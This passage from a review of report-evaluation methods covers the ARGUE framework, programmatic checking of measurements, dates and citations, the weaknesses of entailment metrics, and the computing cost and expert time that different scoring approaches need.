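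A report can have perfect precision under ARGUE even if readers cannot trace most of its sentences to a source. In the ARGUE proposal's worked example, a 16-sentence report on two films answers three of five required questions, for a recall of 0.6. Its precision is 1, but only five sentences count towards that score. The assessor excluded the other 11, most of which had no citation.

ARGUE lists only facts that a source document supports, so a system does not lose points for omitting something it could not have known, as it can when the reference is a human report. However, the framework assumes that the documents are true. The choice of questions is also a matter of opinion, as Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge. They want people to write the list, because one written by a language model could favour reports from similar models.

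The 2024 paper proposes the framework but does not test whether its scores agree with expert judgement. The plan was to use the framework for report writing in NeuCLIR, part of the TREC series of evaluations for search systems.

### Checking numbers, dates and sources

Some facts are simple enough for a program to check without relying on a language model's judgment. To check a measurement, the program finds the number, its unit and the object it describes, converts the unit, and compares the result with the accepted value. It would then accept "30 mm" for a 3 cm crack and reject "9 cm", which no overlap metric can do reliably.

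Connecting the number to the right object is the difficult part, as Kumar's mostly false matches between tweets and official figures showed.

The program also needs a rule for how large a difference must be to matter. In Li and colleagues' edited reports, a single rule such as "within 10%" would separate the harmless change to the breathing tube's distance from the harmful change to the size of the mass, but a specialist would have to confirm that the rule suits other measurements.

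If the list of accepted answers for a date contains only "June", a program that looks for that word will accept "12 June" even if the event happened on 26 June. Mayfield and colleagues therefore say the assessor must also include the more specific answer. Death tolls can differ because sources published them at different times, so the assessor must decide whether to accept several figures or only one.

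To check a citation, a program has to decide whether the cited document supports the sentence. Mayfield and colleagues suggest comparing their meanings with embeddings or, for greater accuracy, testing for entailment, which means checking whether the sentence follows from the document. Embeddings can again miss factual errors, because "a 9 cm crack" and "a 3 cm crack" have very similar embeddings.

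Entailment checkers, which test whether one text supports another, have faults too. One of them, AlignScore, scored the harmful X-ray edits higher on average (71.5) than the harmless ones (63.1). With the best cut-off that Lu and colleagues found, it correctly classified 51% of the harmful edits and 51% of the harmless ones, about the same as guessing.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five recent factuality metrics on 11 data sets of summaries, answers to questions and texts based on retrieved documents. The metrics gave conflicting results and often misestimated a system's accuracy. They were also biased against heavily paraphrased text and against text that drew on distant parts of the source. A factuality metric can therefore give a correct statement a lower score because of its wording, as ROUGE does. The second bias could be a particular problem for situation reports,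 which draw on dozens of source documents.

### Cost, repeatability and expert time

Extraction takes more computing than counting words, but not always much more. The following estimates for 10,000 reports use the speeds that Ostmeier and colleagues and Smit and colleagues measured, with one report or batch at a time:

| Method | Time for 10,000 reports |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 2.5 minutes |
| CheXbert, labelling candidates and references | 2 minutes |
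| GREEN, four reports per batch | 3 hours |
| GPT-4 | up to 61 hours |

The methods ran on different hardware, and CheXbert's speed was measured on short Impression sections, so only the large differences in speed are informative. A developer can also send many requests to a commercial model at once, which reduces the total waiting time without lowering the cost.

Repeatability depends on how the model is run. GREEN and GEMA-Score are nearly as repeatable as ROUGE because they always choose the model's most likely next word. Ostmeier and colleagues still describe the error counts as partly uncontrollable, since even experts disagree on them. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues sometimes had to repeat a request up to five times because the answer was in the wrong format. A company can also change or withdraw its model, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores.

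Privacy also limits the choice. Hospitals usually have to remove patients' details and obtain ethical approval before sending reports to a commercial service. They can avoid this by using open models such as GREEN, which can run on their own computers.

All these methods depend on experts, but at different stages. Smit and colleagues needed 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists to train CheXbert, and Jain and colleagues needed 500 with every relevant word and link marked. Once that is done, anyone can score new chest X-ray reports with no expert help beyond the references, but another kind of report requires a new set of labels. GREEN was easier to extend because its training labels came from GPT-4. Even so, on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, its count of significant errors differed from GPT-4's by 5.3 on average, and further training on other types of scan only reduced this to 3.1.

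An expert has to write a list of required facts for each new case, but the list can then be used to score any number of systems. If a list takes half an hour to write, about as long as clinicians needed to assess one consultation note, lists for 100 cases would take 50 hours. At half an hour per report, an expert would need 1,200 hours to assess the reports of 24 systems on the same cases. The time saving depends on having a program that reliably detects whether a report contains each fact, and Godbole and Jia advise users to check such programs by hand in their own field. Radiology already has several sets of expert-checked errors for this purpose, but someone developing a system to generate bridge inspection reports would probably have to create one.
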